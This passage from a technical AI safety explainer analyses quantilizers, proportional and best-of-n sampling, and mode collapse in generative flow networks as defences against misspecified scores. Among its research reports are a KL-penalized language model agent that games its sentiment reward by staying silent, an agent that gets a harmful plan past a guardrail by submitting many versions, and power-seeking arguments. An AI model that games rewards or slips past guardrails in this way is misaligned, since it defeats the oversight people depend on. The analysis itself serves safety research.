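| Quantilizing, threshold 0.2 | 0.378 | 0.594 | 0.738 |
| Quantilizing, threshold 0.5 | 0.133 | 0.621 | 0.666 |
| Quantilizing, threshold 0.8 | 0.049 | 0.504 | 0.765 |

An agent that picked at random between the goal tiles and the corrupt one would average 0.45 with one goal tile, 0.6 with two and 0.72 with four. The quantilizing agents came close to these averages with two or four goal tiles but fell short with one. Their results varied widely between runs, because an agent that picks the corrupt tile stays on it.

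Softmax is a form of proportional sampling, but its poor results come from sampling actions instead of states, so they aren't evidence against proportional sampling itself. Everitt and colleagues explain them with a case in which one action leads to a good state and many others lead to a corrupt one. Softmax picks among actions, so it nearly always ends up in the corrupt state, while their quantilizing agent picks among states and ends up there half the time. Sampling states in proportion to their rewards would also give about one-half, and a quantilizer that ranked actions would do as badly as softmax. Many actions can also lead to the same state in generative flow networks, which is why they need backward probabilities.

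Carey ran experiments with human demonstrations. Each of his three tasks had a stand-in reward that differed from the true one:

- In Mountain Car, a car has to climb out of a valley, and the stand-in reward was how far right it was. He used 901 recorded attempts.
- In Hopper, a one-legged robot has to move forward, and the stand-in reward was how far it leaned forward. He used 3,835 attempts.
- In Video Pinball, the stand-in reward was the game score, and the true reward subtracted a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers to collect points. He used 380 attempts.

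Carey trained each quantilizer to imitate the top fraction q of the demonstrations, ranked by the stand-in reward, with q between 1% and 50%. He compared them with an imitator of all the demonstrations and with a program trained to maximize the stand-in reward. The quantilizers beat the maximizer on all three tasks. Their results against the imitator were mixed, although Carey summarizes quantilization as outperforming the baselines. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 1% did much better than the imitator, but those with larger q did not clearly beat it. In the other two tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator.

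Video Pinball was the only task where the theory guaranteed anything, because the hidden part of the reward could only be negative there. The weak result may be due to a lack of data. The top 1% of 3,835 attempts is 38 recordings, but the top 1% of 380 is about four, which is very little for training a neural network to play pinball.

### Which base distribution could people trust?

For actions, human behaviour is a natural base distribution. People have acted in the world for a long time, and their ordinary actions seldom cause catastrophes, so 100 times the average harm of those actions may be tolerable. There is no comparable record for theories. A 1% quantilizer with a uniform base over the causal graphs on ten variables would still sample from about 40 quadrillion of them.

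The simplicity prior of the 2025 Scientist AI design is the obvious candidate for the base distribution. But it favors short theories, and nobody has shown that acting on short theories is safe. Starting from this prior also limits learning, which often requires enormous increases in probability. Suppose a true hypothesis starts with a prior of one in a million, and it predicted 30 yes-or-no observations exactly while every rival gave each of them even odds. Its posterior is then about 99.9%. A 1% quantilizer that starts from the prior can raise its probability only to one in 10,000, because it caps every hypothesis, true or overrated, at 100 times its prior.

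Theories that scientists propose would be a better base distribution. If one in 10,000 of them were dangerously wrong, a 1% quantilizer would return a dangerous one at most 1% of the time. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a post on an AI safety forum, makes a similar suggestion for tasks in general, which is to train a model on human text and then prompt it to write as a good person working on the task. It argues that a mild filter would leave the system about as safe as a person but hardly more capable, while a strong one would pick out outputs that are rare under the model, which could include those of a deceptive AI posing as a brilliant human scientist. The method also takes a lot of compute, since finding an output in the top 1% requires about 100 samples. A commenter replied that quantilizers are meant to be safer than systems that search freely, and that unsafe training data is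 the more serious problem.

### When the base distribution is itself a learned model

*RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) identifies a deeper problem with using a learned model as the base. The paper studies language models trained with a KL penalty for departing from the original model, which serves as the base. The original model only approximates the people whose behaviour it learned, so it may give a small probability to an action that people never take, because its training data don't rule that action out. An agent that matches the model exactly has a KL penalty of zero and can still take that action.

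They show how easily an agent could exploit this when the base model is an ideal Bayesian predictor, one that considers every computer program as an explanation of human behaviour and gives shorter programs more weight. Each program has a variant that behaves identically until some event that has never happened before, then switches to maximizing the reward. The variant needs a little extra code to describe the event, the reward and the search for a good plan. If that code came to 20 bits, the variant would start with at least 2⁻²⁰, or about a millionth, of the original's weight. Both programs predict the same things until the event, so earlier data can't change the ratio.

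The predictor therefore always gives about a millionth of its weight to the hypothesis that humans will start maximizing the reward once the event occurs. An agent can wait for the event and then adopt that behaviour, which adds a one-time KL divergence of at most 20 bits. More training data helps a little because fewer simple events remain that have never happened. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest such event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

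A quantilizer would do better here than an agent with a KL budget. With q = 1%, applied to the agent's whole course of behaviour, it could raise the probability of a one-in-a-million behaviour to about one in 10,000 at most. It would still be less safe than the humans, who never behaved that way. The same reasoning applies to theories. A posterior always keeps some weight on a hypothesis that agrees with the accepted theory up to some new situation and then predicts something else. Proportional sampling rarely returns such a hypothesis. The danger comes from a system that searches the posterior for whatever scores best on another measure.

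Cohen and colleagues then looked for the effect in a real language model, Mixtral-8x7B. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation and rewarded it according to how positive a sentiment model rated the student's replies. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half of the maximum reward. The agent's KL budget for the whole conversation was either 10 or 20 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms). They ran three experiments with the 20-nat budget and four with the 10-nat budget, and discarded one of the four because the agent had learned too little.

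With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing, and the student also fell silent. The agent used much of its budget on the first few empty replies, after which silence was the expected continuation and used almost none. It also switched to single line spacing, which fitted more rewards into the conversation. With 10 nats, it was silent only some of the time. Another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, judged the original model's teaching better than the 20-nat agent's in 88.7% of comparisons and better than the 10-nat agent's in 84.7%.

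A 10-nat budget lets an agent concentrate on behaviour that the base model produces about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing. When the conversation was made longer with the same total budget, silence was at least as frequent, even though the KL divergence per word was lower. A low average KL divergence per word is therefore poor evidence that a model has stayed close to its base.

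The experiment supports only part of the theory. As the argument predicts, silence was a simple behaviour that the base model made too easy, but its simplicity did not come from its being optimal. Mixtral is also not an ideal Bayesian predictor.

Their alternative is a pessimistic base model, which gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any model of human behaviour that remains plausible. Suppose three plausible models give action A probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 1, and action B probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0. The pessimistic model gives A 0.7 and B 0, and asks a human for help with the remaining probability of 0.3. If the true model of the humans is among the plausible ones, an action they would never take gets probability zero, so neither a KL-penalized policy nor a quantilizer can take it.

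The agent asks for help less and less over time, because the cubes of its probabilities of asking have a finite sum. But nobody knows how to compute such a model efficiently. Cohen and colleagues suggest approximating it with several networks, though they are reluctant to endorse this where a catastrophe is possible, because the networks could all miss the same plausible explanation. The approach is as strict as the rule in Bengio's original essay and likewise tends to block useful work.

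### Adjustable risk, successors and power-seeking

Demski and Garrabrant object that lowering q seems to improve performance but also raises the risk, until the system fails, possibly without much warning. In the example, lowering q from 1% to 0.1% raises the average learned score from 8.2 to 10.0 but reduces the chance of a sound hypothesis from 90% to 0.1%.

They also point out that a quantilizer has no particular reason to keep quantilizing when it improves itself or builds another system. MIRI answers a similar objection by saying that a quantilizer would avoid handing its work to a maximizer if doing so would be bizarre under the base distribution. This answer is less reassuring if the base is human behaviour and people routinely use powerful optimizers to solve hard problems.

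Research on power-seeking raises another objection. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) uses the example of Pac-Man, where a player can die at once, or survive and reach either an apple or a cherry. For every set of preferences that ranks death first, swapping death with the apple or the cherry gives two others that favour survival. So most preferences favour staying alive, which keeps more options open. The argument applies to decision rules whose choices can be redirected by changing their goal, even if they aren't perfect maximizers. A quantilizer with a uniform base distribution over the three outcomes is such a rule, since swapping two outcomes' scores swaps their chances of being chosen.

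The best reply is to choose a base distribution that is far from uniform. If seizing resources has a one-in-a-million chance under the base, a 1% quantilizer does it with probability at most 1 in 10,000, whatever its goal. The objection then depends on whether anyone can supply such a base. It is weaker for hypotheses, because accepting a causal graph does not keep a system's options open. But the counting still matters, because if scoring errors are arbitrary, the top fraction will tend to come from the largest class of hypotheses, such as complicated causal graphs.

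### Correcting the score instead

Quantilization remains mostly theoretical. LessWrong's encyclopedia-style page *Quantilization* describes it as more of a tool for exploring ideas than a design someone could build. In a discussion on the newsletter of the research organization Forethought, one of its writers said that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) takes a different approach to language models that generate several answers and keep the one with the highest reward. Instead of restricting which answers the system can choose, it lowers the reward of unfamiliar ones:

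corrected reward = learned reward − λ · uncertainty

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. The method needs no trusted base distribution, but the uncertainty estimate has to be small for typical answers and large for unusual ones that the reward model overrates. In the example with 1,001 hypotheses, a penalty of just over 2 on the flawed hypothesis would put it below the sound ones, so even argmax selection would choose a sound one. The method would probably also penalize a correct theory that looked nothing like the training data.

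## When does a sampler turn back into a maximizer?

A proportional sampler turns back into a maximizer when its users raise the scores to a high power, or when they draw many samples and keep the one with the highest score. They do this because sampling in exact proportion to the scores often returns far more mediocre objects than good ones.

### Why users sharpen the scores

*QGFN* (2024), which proposes a greedier kind of generative flow network, gives an example from drug design. Suppose a million molecules score 0.9 and a dozen score 1. The million scores sum to 900,000 and the dozen to 12, so sampling in proportion to score returns one of the dozen about once in 75,000 draws. Raising every score to the power β = 108 would make the two groups roughly equally likely.

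Raising the exponent also amplifies errors in the predicted scores. Suppose the network wrongly gives a score of 1 to 1,000 of the million mediocre molecules. At β = 1, these overrated molecules make up 0.1% of the draws. At β = 108, they make up 98%, and the dozen genuinely good molecules make up about 1%.

The problem gets worse as objects get larger. Jiralerspong, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete Compositional Generation via General Soft Operators and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, consider a sampler that has just built the best possible sequence and must decide whether to stop or add more. With 20 kinds of amino acid and room for five more, it could go on to build 3.2 million full-length sequences. If each scores only a thousandth as much as the best one, their combined score is still 3,200 times as high, and the sampler almost always carries on. *Robust Scheduling with GFlowNets*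 (2023) reports this difficulty in practice. When the score of a computing schedule was simply its speedup, finding fast schedules took a prohibitive number of samples.

In drug design the score measures how desirable a molecule is, so there is no special reason to use β = 1. When the score is a posterior, however, β = 1 samples theories in proportion to their probability. If a million weak theories together hold most of that probability, the data do not yet identify a good one, and a sampler that returns mostly weak theories reflects this correctly. Raising the posterior to the power 8 counts the evidence as if every observation had occurred eight times.

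### The exponents people use

*Synthesizable Molecular Generation via Soft-constrained GFlowNets with Rich Chemical Priors* (2026) describes raising scores to a power β as widely adopted, and uses β = 50 for one task. *Scalable and Cost-Efficient de Novo Template-Based Molecular Generation* (2025) ran one earlier molecule generator at β = 8 for one target protein and 48 for two others, and two more generators at values between 16 and 64. *Symmetry-Aware GFlowNets* (2025) used 1 and 16, and Jiralerspong and colleagues searched over 4, 16, 64 and 256. These values of β are not strictly comparable, because squaring all the scores and halving β gives the same sampler.

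In the example with 1,001 hypotheses, the learned score is 10 for the flawed hypothesis, 8 for each of the ten sound ones and 0.02 for each of the 990 weak ones. The table shows the effect of raising β, or of instead drawing several samples at β = 1 and keeping the top-scoring one.

| Method | Flawed | Sound | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 9.1% | 72.9% | 18.0% |
| β = 2 | 13.5% | 86.4% | 0.1% |
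| β = 8 | 37.3% | 62.7% | 0.0% |
| β = 16 | 78.0% | 22.0% | 0.0% |
| β = 32 | 99.2% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Best of 5 draws | 38.0% | 62.0% | 0.0% |
| Best of 20 draws | 85.2% | 14.8% | 0.0% |

Mild sharpening helps here. At β = 2 the weak hypotheses have almost no probability left, and most of what they lost has gone to the sound ones. Beyond that, sharpening mainly moves probability from the sound hypotheses to the flawed one, whose odds are multiplied by 10/8 with each further unit of β. At β = 50 the sampler would return a sound hypothesis about once in 7,000 draws.

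Sharpening also magnifies random errors. With a million equally good hypotheses, sampling at β = 1 starts to act like argmax selection when scores are typically wrong by a factor of about 200. At β = 53, typical errors of about 10% are enough.

A user can also change β after training. *Learning to Scale Logits for Temperature-Conditional GFlowNets* (2023) trains a single network that takes β as an input. The network was trained at fairly low values of β but produced higher-scoring samples when run at high ones, and did better than networks trained at a high β. So training a sampler at β = 1 does not ensure that people will later run it at β = 1.

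### Keeping the best of n

Best-of-n selection draws n samples and returns the one with the highest score. It has a limit that sharpening lacks. The returned sample can belong to a set F only if at least one of the n draws does, and the chance of that is at most n times the chance for a single draw. Therefore

P(best of n is in F) ≤ n · P(one draw is in F)

This holds for any set and any scores, however wrong. Best-of-20 selection can raise a one-in-a-million hypothesis to one in 50,000 at most.

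*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact probabilities, assuming that no two items have the same score. If a single draw scores no higher than h with probability a, and strictly lower with probability b, then best-of-n returns h with probability aⁿ − bⁿ. This formula depends on the scores only through their ranking. Once an overrated hypothesis is at the top, raising its score further does not change how likely it is to be returned, provided the draws come from a distribution that does not depend on the score.

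Best-of-n and a quantilizer with q = 1/n that uses the sampler as its base distribution have the same cap on how much they can raise an item's probability. By Taylor's theorem on quantilizers, the quantilizer's average score is at least as high as best-of-n's. On average, best-of-20 returns an item at about the 95th percentile of the sampler's output, while drawing from the top 5% returns one at the 97.5th. But best-of-20 stays closer to the sampler, with a KL divergence of at most ln 20 − 19/20, or 2.05, compared with ln 20, or 3.00, for the quantilizer.

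The example with a uniform base shows the difference. Best-of-100 selection returns the flawed hypothesis 9.5% of the time and a sound one 57.4% of the time. In the other 33.1% of cases all 100 draws are weak, so it returns a weak one. The 1% quantilizer returns the flawed hypothesis 10.0% of the time and a sound one otherwise.

The 85.2% in the table is consistent with the cap, because the base there is the proportional sampler, which already draws the flawed hypothesis 9.1% of the time, and 20 times 9.1% is more than 100%. Sampling by the learned score makes that hypothesis about 46 times as likely as it should be, and selecting by the same faulty score raises its probability another ninefold.

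As n grows, selection also depends on a smaller top fraction of the scores. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where*, point out that with n = 64 about half of all picks come from the top 1% of the sampler's output. A flaw confined to that 1% would hardly show in the score's average accuracy, yet it would affect about half of what the system returns. They prove that a larger n never hurts if true quality is bounded and the errors follow a bell curve and are independent of true quality. With heavy-tailed errors, the picks eventually become no better than an ordinary draw. A test on 256 candidates cannot rule out a downturn at larger n, because the extreme errors that would cause it may not have appeared yet.

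*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) combines the two techniques by drawing n candidates and picking one at random, with probability proportional to e^(r/λ), where r is the candidate's reward. A small λ approaches best-of-n selection and a large λ approaches a plain draw. As n grows, the result approaches the distribution that weights everything the sampler could produce by e^(r/λ). If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the KL divergence from that distribution is at most sinh²(1/(2λ))/n. At λ = 1 this bound is 0.27/n, so ten draws are plenty. At λ = 0.1 it is about 5,500/n, so a tight guarantee takes many thousands of draws. The pick is still one of n draws, so no output can become more than n times as likely as in a plain draw. Someone can therefore fix n, lower λ to get sharper samples, and know in advance how far any error can be amplified.

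### Mixing sampling with greedy choices

*QGFN* trains a second network, Q, alongside the generative flow network. The flow into a branch is the total score of everything in it, while Q estimates the average score a sampler will get by entering it. Suppose the left of two doors leads to 100 rooms that each score 1, and the right door leads to one room that scores 100. The flows are equal, so the flow network picks each door half the time, but Q is 1 for the left door and 100 for the right.

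The paper tests three ways of combining the networks, each with a setting p that users can change without retraining:

- The p-greedy version takes the step with the highest Q with probability p, and otherwise follows the flow network.
- The p-quantile version discards the fraction p of steps with the lowest Q, then follows the flow network among the rest.
- The p-of-max version discards steps whose Q is less than p times the best one.

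On a task of assembling molecules from fragments, a standard GFlowNet averaged a reward of 0.780. The p-quantile version averaged 0.955, and its molecules were slightly less similar to one another. In a separate test of the p-of-max version, the researchers switched partway through each molecule to the step that the flow network rated most probable among those the rule would discard. The flow network gave these steps an average probability of 0.035, compared with 0.0026 for an even split among roughly 382 options, but taking them led to much lower rewards.

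These rules respond differently to a scoring error. If choosing among the 1,001 hypotheses were a single step, p-greedy with p = 0.4 would return the flawed one 45% of the time. The p-quantile rule, discarding the bottom 99%, would keep the flawed hypothesis and the ten sound ones, and sampling among those in proportion to their scores would return the flawed one 11% of the time. The p-of-max rule with p = 0.75 would give the same result. But if the learned score overrated the flawed hypothesis 1,000-fold, giving it 200, p-of-max would discard everything else and always return it, while p-quantile would return it 71% of the time.

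Despite its name, the p-quantile version has no guarantee like Taylor's. It counts steps without weighting them by probability, so if the discarded half held 99% of the probability, the remaining steps would become 100 times as likely. The increases also multiply along the path, so even if each step at most doubled in probability, a hypothesis built in 20 steps could become about a million times as likely.

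Jiralerspong and colleagues build the greediness into the training objective instead. Their method adjusts how a state's value depends on the options after it, so that large numbers of mediocre objects no longer outweigh a good one. In designing a fluorescent protein 237 amino acids long, its best setting reached an average score of 2.95 for the distinct candidates it found, compared with 1.90 for a GFlowNet. Those scores were predicted by a network trained on laboratory data, so the result shows that the method is better at finding proteins with high predicted scores, but laboratory tests would be needed to show whether the proteins are brighter.

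They also ask which errors in the score a sampler guards against. In their analysis, an opponent picks the worst true scores from an allowed set, and the sampler does as well as it can against that choice. For the entropy bonus behind GFlowNets, the set contains only true scores higher than the learned ones, whereas the usual worry is that the true scores are lower. They conclude that this bonus gives no meaningful robustness.

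For a single choice, that conclusion depends partly on how the objective is written. Replacing the entropy bonus with a penalty for departing from a uniform distribution subtracts the same constant from every total, so the best sampler stays the same, but the allowed set now includes overrated hypotheses. With two candidates, for example, one true score may be two-thirds of the learned score if the other is twice its learned score. When a hypothesis takes several steps to build, however, the amount subtracted depends on how many options each state offers, so the replacement can change which sampler is best.

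A sampler can also be greedy only during training. Chen, Drapeau and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Exploration-Exploitation in GFlowNets via Markov Chain Perspectives*, change the relative weight α of the forward and backward probabilities, which ordinary GFlowNet training sets to 0.5. With any other α, the trained sampler may no longer match the scores. For causal graphs, α = 0.6 would in effect multiply a graph's score by two-thirds for every arrow, so a graph with ten arrows would have its score cut 58-fold. They therefore start with α away from 0.5 and gradually bring it back, which produced up to ten times as many distinct high-scoring objects as standard training. The final target is still proportional sampling, so this method loses less protection than running QGFN with a high p.

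### Temperature and plans in the Scientist AI proposal

The 2025 Scientist AI proposal discusses giving the inference machine more time to think about hard questions. The machine could use a GFlowNet objective to look for short explanations that reduce its uncertainty about the answer. Bengio and colleagues note that changing the temperature, among other methods, can turn GFlowNets into approximate optimizers. They cite *Ant Colony Sampling with GFlowNets for Combinatorial Optimization* (2024), which combines a GFlowNet with a search procedure modelled on foraging ants and did well on seven benchmark problems.

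They mention this as an advantage, since a better search finds better explanations and can help defend against attacks. It also brings back the weakness of argmax selection. An explanation can reduce uncertainty because it is right or because it exploits an error in the inference machine, and a stronger search finds more explanations of both kinds.

In a second remark, Bengio and colleagues warn that if someone asks the system for a plan of action, "sampling high-probability plans might mimic reward maximization", even though the system has no reward. This can happen at β = 1. Suppose a user asks which plan was followed, given that a difficult goal was reached. The system should sample each plan in proportion to its ordinary probability times the chance that it reaches the goal. This favors plans that are likely to succeed, and the effect is stronger for harder goals. If ordinary plans reach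 the goal one time in a million, and a reckless plan has an ordinary probability of one in a million but always succeeds, then half of the samples will be the reckless plan.

The proposed defences are to have the system predict in a hypothetical setting where its output has no effect on the world, and to check plans with a guardrail. The first removes an incentive to influence events through the answer, but half of the samples would still be the reckless plan, so the guardrail would have to stop it.

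### Averaging instead of picking

The guardrail averages the predictions of all the hypotheses it samples instead of picking the highest-scoring one. Suppose the flawed hypothesis predicts no risk of an accident and all the others predict a 40% risk. The average over many draws is 0.909 × 40%, or about 36%. With only 20 draws, the estimate is typically off by about 2.6 percentage points, and more draws bring it closer. Best-of-n selection instead gets worse with more draws. The best of 20 predicts no risk 85% of the time, and the best of 100 nearly always does.

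Averaging protects against errors in the score only if the samples come from an unsharpened distribution. At β = 8 the average falls to 25%, and at β = 32 it falls to 0.3%, which would pass a guardrail with a 1% limit. So a developer who sharpens the hypothesis generator to get better theories for scientists should not reuse its samples to estimate risk without adjusting them.

Whoever submits plans to the guardrail can also reintroduce selection after the averaging, by trying many versions of a plan. If each version of a harmful plan has an independent 1% chance of wrongly passing, an agent that submits 20 versions has an 18% chance of getting at least one through.

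## What happens when the sampler misses some of the good hypotheses?

If a sampler never produces some of the good hypotheses, the draws they would have received go to the hypotheses it does produce, including any that the score overrates. This failure, called mode collapse, weakens sampling's protection against errors in the score. It is also hard to notice, because a collapsed sampler can pass every test based only on its own output.

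### How a sampler gets stuck

In the simplest form of training, a generative flow network learns only from paths it has just generated. If it finds one good region early, it learns to go there more often, so fewer of its training paths lead anywhere else. Once it stops visiting a region, it gets no more training examples from it, so nothing raises that region's probability again. *Loss-Guided Auxiliary Agents for Overcoming Mode Collapse in GFlowNets* reports that these networks often get trapped in the modes they discover first.

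Suppose that in the example with 1,001 hypotheses, the network samples only the flawed hypothesis and two of the ten sound ones. Their learned scores are 10, 8 and 8, a total of 26. The network learns an estimate of Z, the total score, and that estimate can settle at 26 when the real total is 109.8. The network then draws the flawed hypothesis 38.5% of the time (10/26), compared with 9.1% for a sampler that covers every hypothesis.

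If each hypothesis has a single building path, trajectory balance requires a hypothesis's probability times Z to equal its score. Here 26 × 10/26 = 10 and 26 × 8/26 = 8, so the loss is zero on every hypothesis the network produces.

Real networks give every step at least a tiny probability. Suppose the network gives each missing hypothesis a probability of one in a billion. The loss on each missing sound hypothesis is then (log(26 × 10⁻⁹/8))², or about 382, which is a very strong correction. But the network would draw one of the eight missing sound hypotheses only about once in 125 million samples, so together they add only about 0.000003 to the loss averaged over its draws.

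The limit on exploitation still holds, but only among the hypotheses that the sampler produces. The flawed hypothesis has 0.2 of the 16.2 points of true score in that group, so its share is 1.2% instead of 0.2%. If the learned score overestimates it 50-fold, its share rises to 38.5%.

A common remedy is to replace a small fraction of the network's steps with random ones during training. In *Avoid What You Know*, Dall'Antonia, da Silva and colleagues (2026) explain that this often fails because, if the network has nearly collapsed, both its own steps and the random ones give the missing regions negligible probability. One of their tasks is to design proteins of up to ten amino acids, chosen from 20 kinds. If a tenth of the steps are random and a missing sequence of ten amino acids differs at every position from those the network favors, the chance of building it is about (0.1/20)¹⁰, or one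 in 10²³.

Their own remedy trains a second network to find high-scoring objects that the main one produces too rarely. They prove that if both networks have collapsed onto the same set of objects, the loss still pushes the second network out of that set. On the protein task, this method found about ten times as many distinct sequences with high predicted activity as the methods they compared it with.

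### Two directions of KL divergence

KL divergence depends on which distribution does the averaging. Let q be the sampler's distribution and p the one it should match:

reverse KL = Σ q(h) · log( q(h) / p(h) )

forward KL = Σ p(h) · log( p(h) / q(h) )

Reverse KL averages over what the sampler produces, so a missing hypothesis hardly counts. In the example, the sampler makes each of its three hypotheses 109.8/26 = 4.2 times as likely as it should, so the reverse KL is log 4.2, or 1.44. Forward KL averages over what the sampler should produce. If the sampler gives each missing hypothesis a probability of one in a billion, the forward KL is about 12.4, and at 10⁻¹⁸ it is about 28. It grows without limit as that probability approaches zero, while the reverse KL stays at 1.44.

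*GFlowNets and variational inference* (2022) shows that when a GFlowNet trains on its own samples, trajectory balance reduces the reverse KL divergence. A perfect sampler has a reverse KL of zero, so collapsing onto some of the good hypotheses is not the best solution. But the less probability the sampler gives a hypothesis, the more weakly training pulls the sampler toward it.

*Importance Weighted Score Matching for Diffusion Samplers with Enhanced Mode Coverage* (2025) illustrates the difference by fitting a single bell curve to a target with two peaks. Minimizing the forward KL centres the curve between the peaks, so that it covers both but gives much of its probability to places where the target has little. Minimizing the reverse KL fits the curve to one of the two peaks, so that it misses the other.

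The bigger obstacle to using the forward KL is that it needs samples from p, which the sampler is supposed to supply. Training can reweight the sampler's own draws to imitate p, but Whitammer and colleagues note that this adds noise when the two distributions differ a lot. A GFlowNet can instead train on paths from another source without reweighting, which they argue helps when there are many modes. *Detecting and Mitigating Mode-Collapse for Flow-based Sampling of Lattice Field Theories* (2023), which deals with samplers in physics, points out that the two kinds of training can be combined.

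### What a collapsed sampler does to a risk estimate

Suppose that three of the ten sound hypotheses predict that an action will cause harm, and no other hypothesis does. A full sampler puts the risk at 24/109.8, or 21.9%. The collapsed sampler's answer depends on which two sound hypotheses it happened to keep. If every pair is equally likely, the possibilities are:

| Harm-predicting hypotheses among the two | Chance | Reported risk |
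|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.7% | 0% |
| 1 | 46.7% | 30.8% |
| 2 | 6.7% | 61.5% |

The average over many separately trained samplers would be 18.5%, which is fairly close. But a developer who trains one sampler has nearly an even chance of getting an estimate of zero, and more draws from that sampler would not fix it. After 1,000 draws with no prediction of harm, the usual statistical formula gives a 95% upper limit of about 0.3% on the risk, which would pass a guardrail set at 1%.

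The odds are worse if the hypotheses that predict harm are also harder to find. That is plausible for unprecedented accidents, whose explanations may look unlike the familiar theories that a sampler finds first.

### The remedies in the Scientist AI proposal

In the 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues compare the space of theories to a landscape in which altitude is probability and the modes are mountains. Training is like searching for all the world's mountains with an altimeter and impaired vision. The searcher can guess where other mountains might be from the terrain already covered, but without visiting every spot on the map "there is never any guarantee" of finding them all. Human science has the same limitation, which is why they call its conclusions provisional.

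The proposed remedy is to give the system all existing human theories as hypotheses, so that it can evaluate each one's prior and likelihood. It may still miss better theories that no scientist has proposed.

An incomplete list could still help a great deal. In the example, suppose the collapsed sampler kept none of the three hypotheses that predict harm, and the list supplies one of them. If training then gives that hypothesis its proper weight, the total weight rises from 26 to 34 and the estimated risk rises from zero to 8/34, or 23.5%. The list helps least with new technologies, because the theory that predicts the accident may not have been written down yet.

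Bengio and colleagues separately discuss a second problem, in which the sampler may find the right mode but miss its exact peak, so that some details of a theory are slightly wrong or don't fit together. They consider this easier to handle because existing methods can estimate how large a network's errors are and put a confidence interval around each predicted probability. A guardrail can then use a stricter threshold when the interval is wide. They call this "computational uncertainty" because more computing power reduces it without more data. Such intervals would be less useful against missing modes, because a collapsed sampler will look highly accurate if the method estimates errors only on hypotheses the sampler produces.

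### Can a neutral estimator make up for what the generator leaves out?

In the 2026 design by Fornasiere and colleagues, the neutral estimator protects against the generator's bad proposals by rejecting them, but this does not help when the generator fails to propose a good hypothesis.

If the estimator were perfect, omissions would do no harm, because its one-step answer in the bridge example would already match the 10.8% that comes from considering faulty steel. The generator is useful only because the real estimator's one-step answer is sometimes wrong. If that answer is 2% and the generator never proposes faulty steel as a hypothesis, the system outputs 2%. A generator could also mislead by proposing only true and reassuring statements, and assessing each one accurately would not reveal the omissions.

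Fornasiere and colleagues also want predictions to "flow through an interpretable structure", a causal model that the generator writes out. This makes the reasoning easier to inspect, but it also makes omissions matter more, because a cause the generator leaves out cannot affect the prediction.

One advantage of the estimator over a collapsed sampler is that its probabilities can show when hypotheses are missing. The sampler's probabilities always add up to 100% over the hypotheses it produces, even if it misses some. An estimator that gives each hypothesis its own probability would assign 7.3% to each of the two sound hypotheses and 9.1% to the flawed one. Because only one hypothesis can be true, these probabilities can be added to give 23.7%, which leaves 76.3% for explanations that the generator has not proposed. A guardrail could then bound the risk between 0% and 76.3%, and refuse until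 the generator finds more explanations.

This works only if the estimator can judge how likely it is that the truth lies outside the list, which is hard to do for theories nobody has written down. It can also make the system too cautious. On open questions, unlisted explanations always have some probability, and a guardrail that counts all of it as possible harm could block nearly everything.

### Tests that a collapsed sampler passes

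Many papers on GFlowNets judge a sampler by the number of high-scoring objects it finds, the average score of its best finds, or its "accuracy". Accuracy is the average score of the samples divided by the average that correct sampling would give, capped at 100%. In the example, correct sampling would give an average learned score of 6.7, and the collapsed sampler's average is 8.8, so its accuracy is 100%.

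da Silva, Alves and colleagues (2025), in *When Do GFlowNets Learn the Right Distribution?*, found the same problem in practice. They tested two GFlowNet variants in a configuration that provably samples from the wrong distribution. These variants found more high-scoring objects than a standard GFlowNet, and their accuracy was 100% on every task. The standard network learned the right distribution much better, but its accuracy was between 81% and 97%. They suspect that some earlier published experiments used the faulty configuration.

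Their alternative, Flow Consistency in Subgraphs (FCS), picks small random groups of objects and checks whether the sampler's relative probabilities within each group match the relative scores. If a group contains one sound hypothesis that the collapsed sampler produces and one that it misses, the scores imply a 50:50 split, but the sampler gives 100:0. The average mismatch over many groups closely tracks the true distance between the sampler's distribution and the one the scores define, with a rank correlation of 0.99 for generating sets and 0.90 for generating sequences. FCS took as little as a thousandth of the computation needed to calculate that distance. *Signal from Structure* (2026) used FCS to compare samplers on graph problems, alongside the average score of the top 100 finds.

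If every possible group has some chance of being selected, FCS is zero only for a perfect sampler. In practice, da Silva and colleagues draw their groups from batches of objects generated by a fixed procedure. If that procedure were the collapsed sampler, every group would contain only the three hypotheses it generates, and FCS would be zero.

A sampler can also sample hypotheses in the wrong proportions without missing any of them. Many GFlowNets use graph neural networks, which cannot tell certain graphs apart. Da Silva and colleagues built cases in which adding one link to a graph leads to a score of 0.1 and adding a different link leads to a score of 0.9. The standard network gave each link half the probability throughout training, and more training could not have changed that. Giving the network information about the graph each step would produce solved the problem.

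### Looking for what is missing

*Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect* (Xu, 2026) studies samplers of continuous quantities, such as the positions of atoms. A standard check on these samplers is the effective sample size, which measures how even the ratio of score to probability is across the sampler's draws and equals 1 when the ratio is always the same. One sampler had an effective sample size of about 0.99 even though it reproduced only one of the target's eight components and missed 87% of the probability. In the 1,001-hypothesis example, the ratio is 26 for every draw, so the effective sample size would be exactly 1.

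Xu also proves that the average of these ratios estimates only the part of the total score that the sampler covers, which is 26 in the example. Comparing this estimate with a reliable figure for the whole total, Z, would reveal the gap. *On Generalization for Generative Flow Networks* (Krichel, Malkin and colleagues, 2024) proves that if Z is known, a low loss on a GFlowNet's own samples guarantees a low loss on the correct distribution. With Z fixed at 109.8 instead of 26, the collapsed sampler's loss would be (log 4.2)², or about 2.1, on every path. But nobody can compute Z for large spaces.

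*Convergences guarantees of GFlowNets* proves that the trajectory balance loss bounds the KL divergence from the target. The collapsed sampler shows that such a bound can't hold if training measures the loss only on the network's own samples and also learns Z.

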